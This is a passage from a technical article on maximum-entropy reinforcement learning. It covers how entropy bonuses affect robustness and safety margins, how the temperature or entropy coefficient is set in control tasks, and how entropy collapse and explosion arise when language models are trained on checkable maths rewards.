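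There is also evidence that favouring predictable behaviour can help. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) describes a method that biases policies toward behaviour with less variation. On six simulated locomotion tasks, it earned the highest rewards of the methods compared when the robot's body mass changed, and it also outperformed earlier approaches under action noise. A robot with a heavier body may only need steadier control of the same movement, whereas one that meets an obstacle may need a different route.

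Results from simulated changes may not carry over to a physical robot. These tests mostly change one property at a time, whereas a robot can differ from its simulator in friction, delays, sensors and motor strength all at once. Eysenbach and Levine cite a 2019 report by Haarnoja and colleagues on learning to walk as earlier evidence that MaxEnt policies tolerate disturbances. To isolate the effect of entropy on transfer, researchers would need to train policies in the same simulator with and without the entropy term, then run them on the same robot.

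### Keeping a distance from failure

An entropy term can also make a policy safer by changing the agent's preferred route. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies tasks with failure states that the agent must never enter, such as the squares beyond a cliff edge. An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. In a state with k viable actions, a safe policy has an entropy of at most ln k.

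With four actions, the policy's entropy can reach 1.39 nats in open ground, but only 1.10 beside a cliff that rules out one action. Walking ten steps along the edge can therefore reduce the total entropy bonus by up to 2.9α, where α is the temperature. In a grid-world experiment, raising the temperature moved the policy's most likely path away from the edge. The new path was more robust to random slips but took longer to reach the target.

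This robustness doesn't depend on random actions after training, because the mode of the policy also stays away from the constraints. This addresses part of the objection to deploying a deterministic version of a soft-optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues tested the policies with more action noise than in training and found that those that preserved more viable actions generally violated the constraints less. Their evidence for this link between entropy and robustness is experimental, and they leave a fuller theory to later work.

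Their proofs cover enforcing the constraints in ordinary training by penalising failure. A large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe if there is no entropy term. An entropy term keeps some probability on every action, so a finite penalty can make the policy as close to safe as the designer wants, but not completely safe. Above a certain finite penalty, however, the policy's mode (its most likely action in each state) matches that of the policy that obeys the constraints exactly.

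This works only if the designer knows which states are failures. If a delivery robot's reward doesn't account for the danger of a staircase, stepping toward the stairs looks as viable as any other action, and the entropy term doesn't discourage it. Entropy isn't the only way to get the effect. Massiani and colleagues point to a well-known textbook example in which an agent with no entropy term in its objective learns from its own occasional random actions to keep away from a cliff.

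### Putting the worst case in the objective

In preliminary tests by Yu and colleagues, SACLite was about as robust as SAC, which suggests that the robustness may come mainly from acting randomly during training. If that result holds up, a designer could get similar robustness without counting later entropy as reward.

A more direct approach is to specify the changes that might occur and optimise against them. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, start from the observation that soft-optimal policies are sensitive to the transition probabilities, which the designer may have estimated badly. They keep the entropy term but let an adversary choose the dynamics from a set Q. If the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, the value of an action becomes

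Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min E[V(s′)],

where the minimum is over the permitted transition probabilities for that state and action. The policy is still the softmax of these values. Mai and Jaillet prove that repeated updates converge to a unique solution, and that computing it takes only modestly more work than solving the problem without an adversary. They extend the result to sets that link the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state, which requires solving a harder convex problem at each update.

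A single choice shows how this differs from using an entropy term alone. Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with an estimated probability of 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, while a safe action is worth 8. With no discounting and α = 1, the risky action has an expected value of 9, and the ordinary soft-optimal policy takes it 73% of the time. Raising the temperature brings this closer to 50% but never makes the safe action more likely than the risky one. If the designer allows for a failure probability of up to 0.3, the risky action is worth only 7 in the worst case, and the robust policy takes it 27% of the time. The robust policy's average return is 7.73, compared with 7.27 for the ordinary policy, when the failure probability really is 0.3, but 8.27 compared with 8.73 when it is 0.1.

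Twice-regularised decision processes, which Derman, Geist and Mannor introduced in 2021, use a penalty instead of an explicit adversary. Ashlag and colleagues explain that this penalty depends on the value function, so it can reflect how much a changed transition would reduce the return. An entropy term depends only on the action probabilities, so it can't reflect this effect.

Both approaches require the designer to describe the possible changes. Describing too narrow a set leaves the agent vulnerable to changes outside it, while too broad a set makes the agent needlessly cautious. Eysenbach writes in his blog post that he and Levine don't claim MaxEnt RL will outperform methods designed for robustness. He suggests it as a simple alternative that needs no extra code, although the designer still has to choose a temperature.

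## Setting the temperature in control tasks

The temperature α sets how much reward a nat of entropy is worth. A value that suits one task can be useless in another because rewards come in different units and total entropy grows with the number of action dimensions. In *DIME*, Celik, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions to run, using a range of fixed temperatures. The dog learned nothing at α = 0.1 and did best at 0.001. At 0.00001 and below, it explored too little and its final behaviour was worse.

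A rough calculation explains the failure at α = 0.1. Rewards in this suite range from 0 to 1 per step. If each action dimension runs from −1 to 1, narrowing the policy's spread from the whole range to a width of 0.37 reduces entropy by 1.69 nats. Over 38 dimensions the reduction is 64 nats, which lowers the entropy bonus by 6.4 per step at α = 0.1, more than the maximum reward of 1. At α = 0.001, the bonus falls by only 0.064 per step.

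The right temperature also changes during training. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.1 per step early on and 5 per step once it is skilled. At γ = 0.99, the values of its states rise from about 10 to 500. If a poor action lowers the value by 1%, the gap between the better action and the poor one grows from 0.1 to 5. At α = 0.5, the better action is 1.2 times as likely as the poor one at the start of training and 22,000 times as likely at the end.

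### An entropy floor in place of a bonus

Haarnoja and colleagues proposed that the designer choose the amount of randomness and let the algorithm find the price. Their problem is to maximise the expected return subject to

E[−ln π(aₜ|sₜ)] ≥ H̄ at every step t,

where H̄ is the target entropy. The expectation averages over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic in some states and very random in others.

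At the last step, adding a Lagrange multiplier α for the constraint gives

E[r] + α(H(π) − H̄), with α ≥ 0.

For any α, the term −αH̄ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the softmax policy with temperature α. The correct α makes this maximum as small as possible. If the policy's entropy is below the floor, the bracket is negative, so raising α reduces the maximum. If the entropy is above the floor, lowering α reduces it. The correct α is therefore the one at which the entropy equals H̄, or zero if the policy exceeds the floor even at α = 0. Because the expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and the entropy is concave, this solves the constrained problem exactly. The same argument works backward through earlier steps, with soft Q-values in place of rewards and a separate multiplier for each step.

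SAC simplifies this to one multiplier for all steps, and adjusts it a little after each update of the critic and actor:

α ← α − λ(Ĥ − H̄).

Here λ is a step size and Ĥ is the policy's average entropy over a batch of recorded states. The temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. The convergence proof for this kind of alternating update assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method worked well on all their benchmark tasks. The recorded states include some that the current policy no longer visits, so the policy can meet the entropy target on the batch but miss it on the states it now visits.

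### How the floor changes the optimum

A floor on entropy and a fixed entropy bonus define different problems. In the two-armed bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, a floor of 0.582 nats gives the same policy as a fixed bonus with α = 1, which pulls the worse arm 26.9% of the time. If the gap between the rewards grows, the two methods give different policies.

| Gap between the arms | Worse arm, fixed α = 1 | Reward lost | Worse arm, floor of 0.582 nats | Reward lost | α needed for the floor |
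|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.269 | 26.9% | 0.269 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.142 | 26.9% | 0.807 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 26.9% | 2.69 | 10 |

The main advantage of the entropy floor is that it makes the policy independent of the reward scale. However, it removes the protection that a fixed temperature gives against very bad actions. With a fixed temperature, the agent can act less randomly when randomness would lose too much reward, and in a two-armed bandit it never loses more than about 0.28α. A floor requires the agent to stay random however much reward it loses, though in a task with many states it can avoid most of the loss by being random where mistakes have little effect on reward, provided there are enough such states.

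Another difference appears in tasks that can end early. If the entropy floor applies to the average over the steps the agent takes, each step contributes α(H − H̄) to the objective, which averages zero when the policy meets the entropy target exactly. SAC's critic includes αH but omits −αH̄, and this omission causes the reward inflation that Yu and colleagues found. Their SACZero subtracts the running average of the entropy reward, which comes close to restoring the missing term.

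### What the default target means

The usual entropy target for continuous actions is minus the number of action dimensions. Wang and Ni (2020), in *Meta-SAC*, point out that nobody had explained where this formula comes from or whether it suits every task. They also find it odd to replace one setting that needs tuning, the temperature, with another, the target.

The formula sets a target entropy of −1 nat per action dimension. A uniform distribution of width w has an entropy of ln w, so −1 nat corresponds to a width of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If actions run from −1 to 1, that is 18% of the range. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²), which equals −1 when σ is about 0.09. If a designer rescales the same actions to run from −10 to 10, the default target corresponds to a uniform distribution over only 1.8% of the range.

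The target applies to the total entropy across action dimensions, so entropy can be spread unevenly among them. A robot with eight joints has a target of −8 nats. It could meet this target by moving four joints uniformly at random, at 0.69 nats each, and controlling the other four with a standard deviation of 0.016.

Whether a target of −1 nat per dimension is suitable depends on how much precision the task requires. Suppose each action has one dimension, and the agent succeeds only if the action falls in a window of width 0.1. Under the default target, no policy can hit the window more than 75% of the time, however large the reward for success. A Gaussian with this entropy, centred on the window, succeeds only 43% of the time. With a fixed temperature of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for success, the softmax policy would succeed 99.9% of the time.

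### Diffusion policies with the same target

Recent methods have replaced SAC's Gaussian actor but kept its temperature tuning. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so it can represent distributions with several peaks. Celik and colleagues' DIME trains such a policy to maximise reward plus entropy. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) introduced AMDP, which trains diffusion policies with much less computation. AMDP keeps the entropy floor because, as in SAC, the scale of the values often changes as the policy improves.

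Their list of settings shows little agreement on the target, even among methods tested on the same tasks. REPPO is a competing method that uses a Gaussian policy.

| Target per dimension (nats) | Equivalent uniform width | Equivalent Gaussian standard deviation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.15 | REPPO |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | AMDP |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.004 | DIME |

The equivalents are only approximate for AMDP and DIME. The exact entropy of a diffusion policy is hard to compute, so both methods keep a lower bound on it at the target. The policy's true entropy may therefore exceed the target by an unknown amount.

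Thilges and colleagues also found that less randomness helped after training. On simulated humanoid walking tasks, REPPO's final return was slightly higher than AMDP's. But when AMDP generated 16 actions at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value, it outperformed every other method. Some of this gain may come from the extra search rather than the reduced randomness, but in either case the policy that met its entropy target was not the best one to deploy.

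### Targets that the policy cannot reach

For discrete actions, designers usually set the target entropy as a fraction of the maximum, which is ln n for n actions. An early version of SAC for discrete actions used 98%. With nine actions, a policy with that much entropy can give its most likely action a probability of at most about 21%, compared with 11% under a uniform policy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor–Critic*, argue that in most environments no good policy is that random.

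A policy may also fail to reach a very low entropy target. In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has nine actions, Xu and colleagues set the target at 1% of the maximum, or 0.022 nats, but the policy's entropy levelled off at about 0.1 nats. They explain that some actions in the game have nearly the same effect, so the agent has no reason to prefer one of them. An exact tie between two actions in one out of every seven states would be enough to keep the average entropy near 0.1 nats.

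Because the entropy always stayed above the target, the update kept lowering the temperature, which fell exponentially toward zero. A temperature of zero is correct for the constrained problem, since a floor that the policy exceeds without losing return has a multiplier of zero. During training, however, it is harmful because the entropy term disappears while the critic is still inaccurate, and the actor settles on whichever actions have the highest estimated values at that point. Xu and colleagues add that such a policy is hard to correct later, because its action probabilities are so close to zero and one that they barely respond to further training. In *BattleZone*, where the lowest achievable entropy is close to zero, the same 1% target did not cause a collapse.

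Target entropy scheduled SAC (TES-SAC) starts with the target entropy at ln n. It tracks a moving average and standard deviation of the policy's entropy, and multiplies the target by a constant below 1 when the average is close to the target and the standard deviation is small. The policy therefore becomes less random only as fast as training can follow. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, lowering the target on a fixed timetable performed much worse and drove the temperature very high early in training.

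"Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic" compared TES-SAC with constant entropy targets of 98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum in 24 environments, mostly Atari games, with three runs each. TES-SAC did best in eight, more than any one constant. This is a modest result, since four equally good methods would each do best in six on average. But the best constant varied from game to game, and a designer wouldn't know it in advance. TES-SAC has settings of its own, including the threshold for the standard deviation. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, raising this from 0.03 to 0.07 changed how quickly the target fell but had little effect on the score.

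The schedule suits an algorithm with a separate actor. In soft Q-learning, which computes its policy directly from the values, a lower temperature changes the policy at once. When Xu and colleagues tried the schedule with soft Q-learning, the score in *Seaquest* dropped to zero after the schedule lowered the target entropy.

### One temperature for all states

A single temperature allows the agent to be more random in some states than in others. Suppose that near the best action a*, the value falls by k(a − a*)². The softmax policy is then a Gaussian with variance α/(2k), so it is ten times narrower in a state where k is a hundred times larger. The expected loss in value is k × α/(2k) = α/2 in both states. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted this variation, so they rejected a fixed entropy for each state.

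The tuning rule causes problems because it responds to the policy's average entropy across states. If most states in a task require precision, the average falls below the target, and the rule raises the temperature in all states, including those where an error is fatal. If most states require no precision, the average rises above the target, and the rule lowers the temperature everywhere. Suppose a one-dimensional action between −1 and 1 doesn't matter on nine steps out of ten, and the policy chooses it uniformly on those steps. To bring the average down to −1 nat, the entropy on the tenth step would have to be about −16 nats, which for a Gaussian means a standard deviation of about 0.00000002. No controller needs that precision, so the average stays above the target and the rule keeps lowering the temperature toward zero, as in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

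A single temperature also can't correct soft values that are misleading only in certain states. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem with SAC-AdaEnt. A designer could instead learn a temperature for each state, but would then need a target for each state.

### Learning the temperature from the return

Wang and Ni's method, Meta-SAC, avoids the need for a target entropy by adjusting the temperature α according to its effect on performance. It first updates the actor at the current α. It then estimates the value of the updated policy's mean action in the task's starting states and differentiates that value with respect to α. Since the updated policy depends on α, the derivative indicates whether a slightly higher or lower temperature would have produced a better policy. A derivative taken through a learning step like this is called a metagradient.

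Wang and Ni tested Meta-SAC on four simulated walking and running tasks, with five runs each. On three of them, it performed about as well as SAC with automatic tuning and slightly worse than SAC with a fixed temperature chosen by search for each task. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid robot, Meta-SAC's final return was 10% higher than that of the other methods. SAC's automatic temperature leveled off soon after training began, while Meta-SAC's changed far more and was almost zero late in training. Wang and Ni suggest that a large entropy term helped the humanoid explore early on, and that a small one later let it exploit what it had learned.

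The result favours a temporary entropy term, partly because of how Meta-SAC evaluates temperatures. It scores each temperature by the value of the mean action, which doesn't reward randomness in the final policy. Each derivative also covers only one update, so it could miss benefits of exploration that appear much later. Wang and Ni partly compensate by keeping later entropy in the values, after finding that values without it gave worse results.

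### Entropy as a temporary aid

Ahmed and colleagues found smoother optimisation landscapes with more random policies. This is a reason to train with an entropy term, but not to keep it to the end. Suppose, for example, that the reward as a function of the action a has two bell-shaped peaks, one of height 1 at a = 0 and one of height 2 at a = 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A deterministic policy that starts near 0 and follows the gradient stops at the lower peak and earns about 1. If the agent adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average reward as a function of the mean action has only one peak, at about 0.88, and the gradient leads there from any starting point. If the agent then gradually removes the noise, the mean moves to 1 and the reward rises to 2. If it keeps the noise, it earns 0.82, less than the policy that stopped at the lower peak.

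Annealing the temperature α, which means reducing it to zero, also makes the final optimum a reward-optimal policy. For continuous actions, annealing α is simpler than annealing the target entropy, because entropy has no lower limit and the designer would have to decide where to stop lowering the target. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001 still has a finite entropy of −5.5 nats.

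Restoring the objective doesn't guarantee that training will find its optimum. If the higher peak in the example has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the noise almost hides it. The averaged reward then peaks at about 0.04, and removing the noise leaves the agent at the lower peak. Annealing can therefore leave the agent with the error-tolerant actions that the entropy term favored. One example from an actual training run is the two-legged robot that Yu and colleagues found doing the splits long after the entropy reward had mostly decayed.

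### What annealing gives up

Annealing the entropy term removes most of the theoretical reason for using it to gain robustness. With n actions, the guarantee by Brekelmans and colleagues covers a reduction of at most α ln n in any one reward, and this limit shrinks to zero with α. Behaviour also becomes less varied. If two routes are worth 10 and 9.9, a soft-optimal driver takes the second on 27% of trips at α = 0.1, but on only one trip in 22,000 at α = 0.01, which gives almost no protection if the first road closes.

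Some kinds of robustness may survive after the entropy bonus is removed. When Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues removed it early in training, the policy still tolerated sensor noise. The distance from cliff edges that Massiani and colleagues observed is less likely to last, because it depends on including entropy in the value function. Without the bonus, further training would move the route back toward the edge if that path is shorter.

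Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small physical four-legged robot with SAC on flat ground for about two hours. It then walked on a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs without further training. They credit entropy maximisation during training, but the evidence is only suggestive because they report no comparison with a policy trained without entropy, or with one whose entropy term they had annealed.

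Automatic tuning is also a poor fit for a designer who wants a robustness guarantee. The size of the robust set depends on α, and under an entropy floor, training determines α and may leave it close to zero. A designer who knows roughly how wrong the reward could be can instead choose α to cover that error. For example, covering an overestimate of 0.5 on one of four actions requires keeping α above 0.5/ln 4, or about 0.36, until training ends. The temperature's dependence on reward units is an advantage here, because the errors are in the same units.

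## The entropy coefficient in training language models

Researchers who train language models call the temperature the entropy coefficient. This coefficient is hard to set because the action set is large and the tasks are long. A simulated walking robot controls a few joints for up to about a thousand steps, whereas a language model may pick from more than 100,000 tokens at each of several thousand steps.

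### Rewards for answers that a program can check

The clearest experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a question with a known answer, usually in mathematics, and writes a solution. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. At each token, the state is the question plus the text the model has written so far.

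Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, is a version of PPO without a critic. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every token in that answer. If four of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the update.

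The entropy bonus is the coefficient α times the average entropy over the L tokens of the answer:

(α/L) Σₜ H(π(·|sₜ)).

The advantages depend only on correctness, so, as with PPO's standard bonus, a token gets no credit for making later tokens more random. The length of the answer still matters, because GRPO averages the reward term over the tokens as well as the entropy. Multiplying both terms by the length L shows that training weighs the reward for one whole answer against the total entropy of its tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens at α = 0.001, one extra nat per token is worth 1 in total, which is half the difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer when half the group is right.

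### Collapse and explosion

Without an entropy bonus, the model often becomes nearly deterministic early in training. Researchers call this entropy collapse. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems. Its entropy averaged 0.366 nats per token before training and 0.018 after GRPO with four updates per batch of answers. The lower figure is about the entropy of a choice between two options where one is picked 399 times in 400.

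Jin and colleagues trace the collapse in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. The model mostly samples tokens it already considers likely, so reinforcing a correct answer usually raises the probability of those tokens further. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.88 nats when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. Collapse also limits what the model can learn, because a group of near-identical answers tends to be all correct or all incorrect.

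Entropy explosion is the opposite failure, in which randomness rises until the output degrades. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 46,000 problems with a coefficient of 0.005, and entropy exploded at step 40 of a planned 714. The distribution for the first token of an answer had become almost uniform over the vocabulary, and the text was meaningless. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy did not explode, but the bonus barely affected it, and accuracy averaged 44.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 44.2% without a bonus.

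In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.001 slowed the entropy collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training. The largest usable coefficient was therefore less than twice the smallest in one setting, and there may have been no usable coefficient in the other.

The best coefficient also depends on how hard the questions are. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on easy school problems and on hard competition problems. Raising the coefficient improved accuracy on the hard set and reduced it on the easy one. At 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and answers became much longer. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain the loss on easy questions. Once all the sampled answers to a question are right, the reward no longer affects the update, so only the bonus does, and it makes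 a policy that already works more random.

Many recipes avoid the problem by leaving out the bonus. Zhang and colleagues list several, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They also cite He and colleagues (2025), who found that a slight change of model or dataset can make a helpful coefficient harmful. Some recipes also drop a different regulariser, the KL penalty toward a reference model.

### Why the workable range is so narrow

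With a large vocabulary, a model can raise its entropy bonus by putting a little probability on senseless tokens, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether tokens make sense. If a model moves 1% of its probability from one sensible token and spreads it evenly over 100,000 senseless ones, its entropy rises by 0.17 nats. Doing this at every position earns about the same bonus as choosing with equal probability between two equally good words at every fourth position.

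A language model has a real choice of next token at only a few positions. Jiang and colleagues found that the untrained model's high-entropy tokens were mostly words such as "To", "Once" and "Then", which set the direction of the reasoning. Most other tokens complete a phrase or a formula and have little entropy. An entropy bonus averaged over all tokens still rewards randomness equally at both kinds of position.

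The earlier calculation for many actions gives a rough idea of how large α can be. With 100,000 inferior tokens, keeping the chance of picking one below 1% at a single position requires an action gap of about 16α. When half the answers in a group are right, GRPO divides the reward by a standard deviation of 0.5, which doubles it, so an inferior token has to lower the chance of a right answer by about 8α. At α = 0.1 this is 81 percentage points, and few single tokens can lower the chance that much. At α = 0.001 it is 0.8 points.

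During training, the entropy bonus depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, while the reward depends only on the tokens the model samples. A senseless token with a probability of one in ten million can therefore become a hundred times more likely before it appears often enough to lower the reward.

As in the earlier 200-step task, small error rates add up over a long answer. A model that makes one fatal error per 1,000 tokens on average completes a 1,000-token solution 37% of the time. Jiang and colleagues describe how early uncertainty makes later text more uncertain, which in turn compounds. The reward also stops providing a training signal, because if the later tokens are random, no earlier token affects the answer and the action gaps disappear. Every sampled answer is wrong, so every advantage is zero and only the entropy bonus still trains the model.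 A model whose entropy has exploded is therefore unlikely to recover while the coefficient stays the same.

### Adaptive coefficients

One remedy is to adjust the coefficient during training. In a rule by He and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues tested, the designer sets an entropy floor. After each update, the coefficient rises by a fixed step if entropy is below the floor and falls by the same step otherwise. The bonus applies only while entropy is below the floor.

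Adaptive entropy regularisation (AER), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, sets the target at a fraction of the entropy at the start of training, 40% by default. This matters because starting entropy varies with the model, the dataset and the sampling temperature. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = max(0, αₜ + η sign(H* − Hₜ)),

where H* is the target, Hₜ the current entropy and η the step size. SAC's automatic tuning works in a similar way, but its steps are proportional to the shortfall.

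AER then scales the coefficient for each question. If g is the share of sampled answers that are right, the question's coefficient is

αₜ × max(0, 0.2 − g)/0.2.

A question gets the full coefficient if the model never answers it correctly, half if the model is right 10% of the time, and none if it is right 20% of the time or more. The default step size is 0.005, equal to the coefficient that caused the explosion at step 40. AER can probably use such large steps because the bonus applies only to hard questions and the next update can reverse the change.

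On Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 46.0% with plain GRPO and 48.8% with a tuned fixed coefficient. Adapting the coefficient alone raised it to 53.5%, scaling by difficulty alone to 53.7%, and both together to 55.4%. On a model with 30 billion parameters, AER raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, from 25.7% to 33.0%.

### Bonuses for selected tokens

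Jiang and colleagues limit where the entropy bonus applies with a method called SIREN. At each position, it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a fixed share of the total probability, and computes entropy among those. Suppose the share is 0.9 and the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. SIREN rescales these to 2/3 and 1/3, for an entropy of 0.64 nats, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so spreading a little probability over senseless tokens does not increase the bonus. SIREN also applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy in each answer.

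The third part replaces the bonus with a penalty, α(H − H₀)², where H is the entropy of the selected tokens and H₀ is its value at the start of training. Differentiating the penalty shows that it acts like an entropy bonus with coefficient 2α(H₀ − H). It pushes entropy up when H is below H₀ and down when H is above it, and the push weakens as H approaches H₀.

This third part mattered most. With the masks but an ordinary bonus, entropy rose far too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and average accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 46.1% when all three parts were used. A likely reason is that the first mask admits more tokens as the distribution flattens, since more are then needed to make up the same share of the probability.

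SIREN's gain was larger when the model answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, averaging 54.6% compared with 48.7% for training without a bonus. The most striking individual results were reported leads of 6.6 points over the best rival on each AIME benchmark, but each benchmark has only 30 questions, so each lead amounts to two questions. Jiang and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by testing on the same five benchmarks, which tends to inflate scores.

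### Activations that enforce a floor

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (ERA; Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) builds the entropy floor into the network's output. For a robot with a Gaussian policy, it passes the network's standard deviations through a function that keeps their combined entropy above a target. It uses a different method for language models. Most tokens there should be nearly certain, so a floor for every token would corrupt the text.

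After the model has written its answers, ERA checks the most uncertain fifth of each answer's tokens. If their average entropy is too low, ERA doubles the logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) of tokens with positive advantages before computing the update. The update then pushes the policy toward higher entropy, because it treats the sampled tokens as if they came from the sharper distribution that doubling produces and corrects for that distribution's overconfidence. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, doubling their logits changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. The correction is proportional to the original probabilities minus the sharpened ones, so it lowers the first token's probability and raises the second's.

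Kang and colleagues' derivation shows that, for language models, ERA is equivalent to adding a KL term that flattens the policy whenever entropy is low, although they present ERA as leaving the original objective unchanged. The term's weight is the total positive advantage, so unlike a fixed bonus, it vanishes on questions where all the answers are right. Their proof of an entropy floor for language models relies on several assumptions, including that ordinary updates reduce entropy slowly enough for the correction to keep up.

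On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ERA averaged 50.2% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.7% for GRPO.

### Clipping as entropy control

PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set factor, usually 1.2, during the updates on one batch. A probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Unlikely tokens that led to right answers therefore gain little. DAPO raises the factor to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher.

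Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper clipping limit, a method called Clip-Higher, reversed the entropy collapse, with entropy ending at 0.54 nats instead of 0.018. Loosening the lower limit, which lets unlikely tokens from wrong answers lose probability faster, made the collapse slightly worse. Removing clipping left entropy at 0.067. Clip-Higher doesn't set a target for entropy, so entropy can drift. A related method, Clip-Cov, blocks updates for some of the likely, high-advantage tokens that contribute most to the collapse.

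These changes may not carry over to robots. Kang and colleagues tried raising the upper limit to several values with PPO on a simulated running robot, using ten random seeds, and saw at most marginal gains.

Clipping is also relevant to the main dispute about entropy, because it prevents collapse without rewarding the model for randomness. Once every sampled answer is right, the advantages are zero and nothing pushes the policy away from its optimum. If clipping brings the same gains as an entropy bonus, those gains don't depend on changing the objective. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the clipping method Clip-Cov averaged 55.0% on the 8-billion-parameter model, almost the same as the 55.4% for AER, which uses an entropy bonus.

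### Better search or a different optimum

If an entropy bonus raises the share of right answers on the training questions, training without it must have stopped short of its optimum, and the bonus helped by improving the search. A gain on new questions could also come from the more random policy generalising better.

Comparing success on a single attempt with success across many attempts helps to separate these effects. Making a policy more random after training usually lowers its success rate on a single attempt but raises the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found improvements in both measures.

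| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 64.3% | 8.8% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% | 47.1% |
| GRPO with AER | 31.4% | 72.4% | 25.1% | 62.8% |

GRPO alone made the model better at its first attempt but slightly less likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. With AER, the model did better on both measures, which suggests that it found solutions that it didn't find with GRPO alone. This also fits the finding that average accuracy was highest, at 55.8%, when the bonus applied only to questions that the model never answered correctly. On those questions the reward provides no learning signal, so the bonus can help only by making the model try something else. But accuracy was just 0.4 points higher than with the default setting, and AIME 2025 was also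 used to select the checkpoints.

The gains were much smaller in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. The coding benchmark tests a skill outside the mathematical training data.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, 64 attempts | Coding, one attempt | Coding, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% | 34.6% |
| Adaptive bonus, floor of 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% | 33.1% |
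| Adaptive bonus, floor of 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% | 32.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% | 32.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% | 34.6% |

Accuracy on a single mathematics question hardly depended on the final entropy. The model still learned when entropy was held near its starting level, so performance can improve without entropy collapse. But holding entropy there didn't help much, as the higher entropy floor beat plain GRPO by less than half a point.

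On coding, the adaptive bonus with the higher floor halved the success rate for single attempts, but success in 64 attempts fell only slightly. The model could still solve most of the same problems, but less reliably, as expected from a more random final policy. Jin and colleagues sampled at a decoding temperature of 1, which leaves the trained probabilities unchanged, so any randomness left in the policy after training affected the answers.

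Decoding at a temperature below 1 hides much of that harm, because dividing the logits by a number below 1 favours likely tokens. If a model has spread 1% of its probability evenly over 100,000 senseless tokens, decoding at 0.6 reduces their combined share to about 0.00002%. Jiang and colleagues tested at 0.6, and Kang and colleagues at 0.7 or by always taking the most likely token. Like tests of SAC by its mean action, their results are therefore mainly evidence about entropy as a training aid.

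The most direct test would be to copy a model partway through training, remove the bonus from one copy, and compare the two at the end. None of these experiments did that. Kang and colleagues came closest, training for 600 steps with an entropy floor of 0.45 and then for 500 with a floor of 0.2. They lowered the floor to keep training stable and reduce entropy in a controlled way, and their main results don't include a run that stayed at 0.45 throughout. Jiang and colleagues suggest annealing as future work.

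Evidence on robustness is mixed. Kang and colleagues report that ERA beat GRPO by an average of 16.9% on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, which are far from its mathematical training data. This conflicts with the losses on coding, although the difference in decoding may explain part of the conflict. Jin and colleagues did find one clear benefit of the final policy's entropy. GRPO made the model more confident in both wrong and right answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them, and a positive entropy coefficient reduced both effects.

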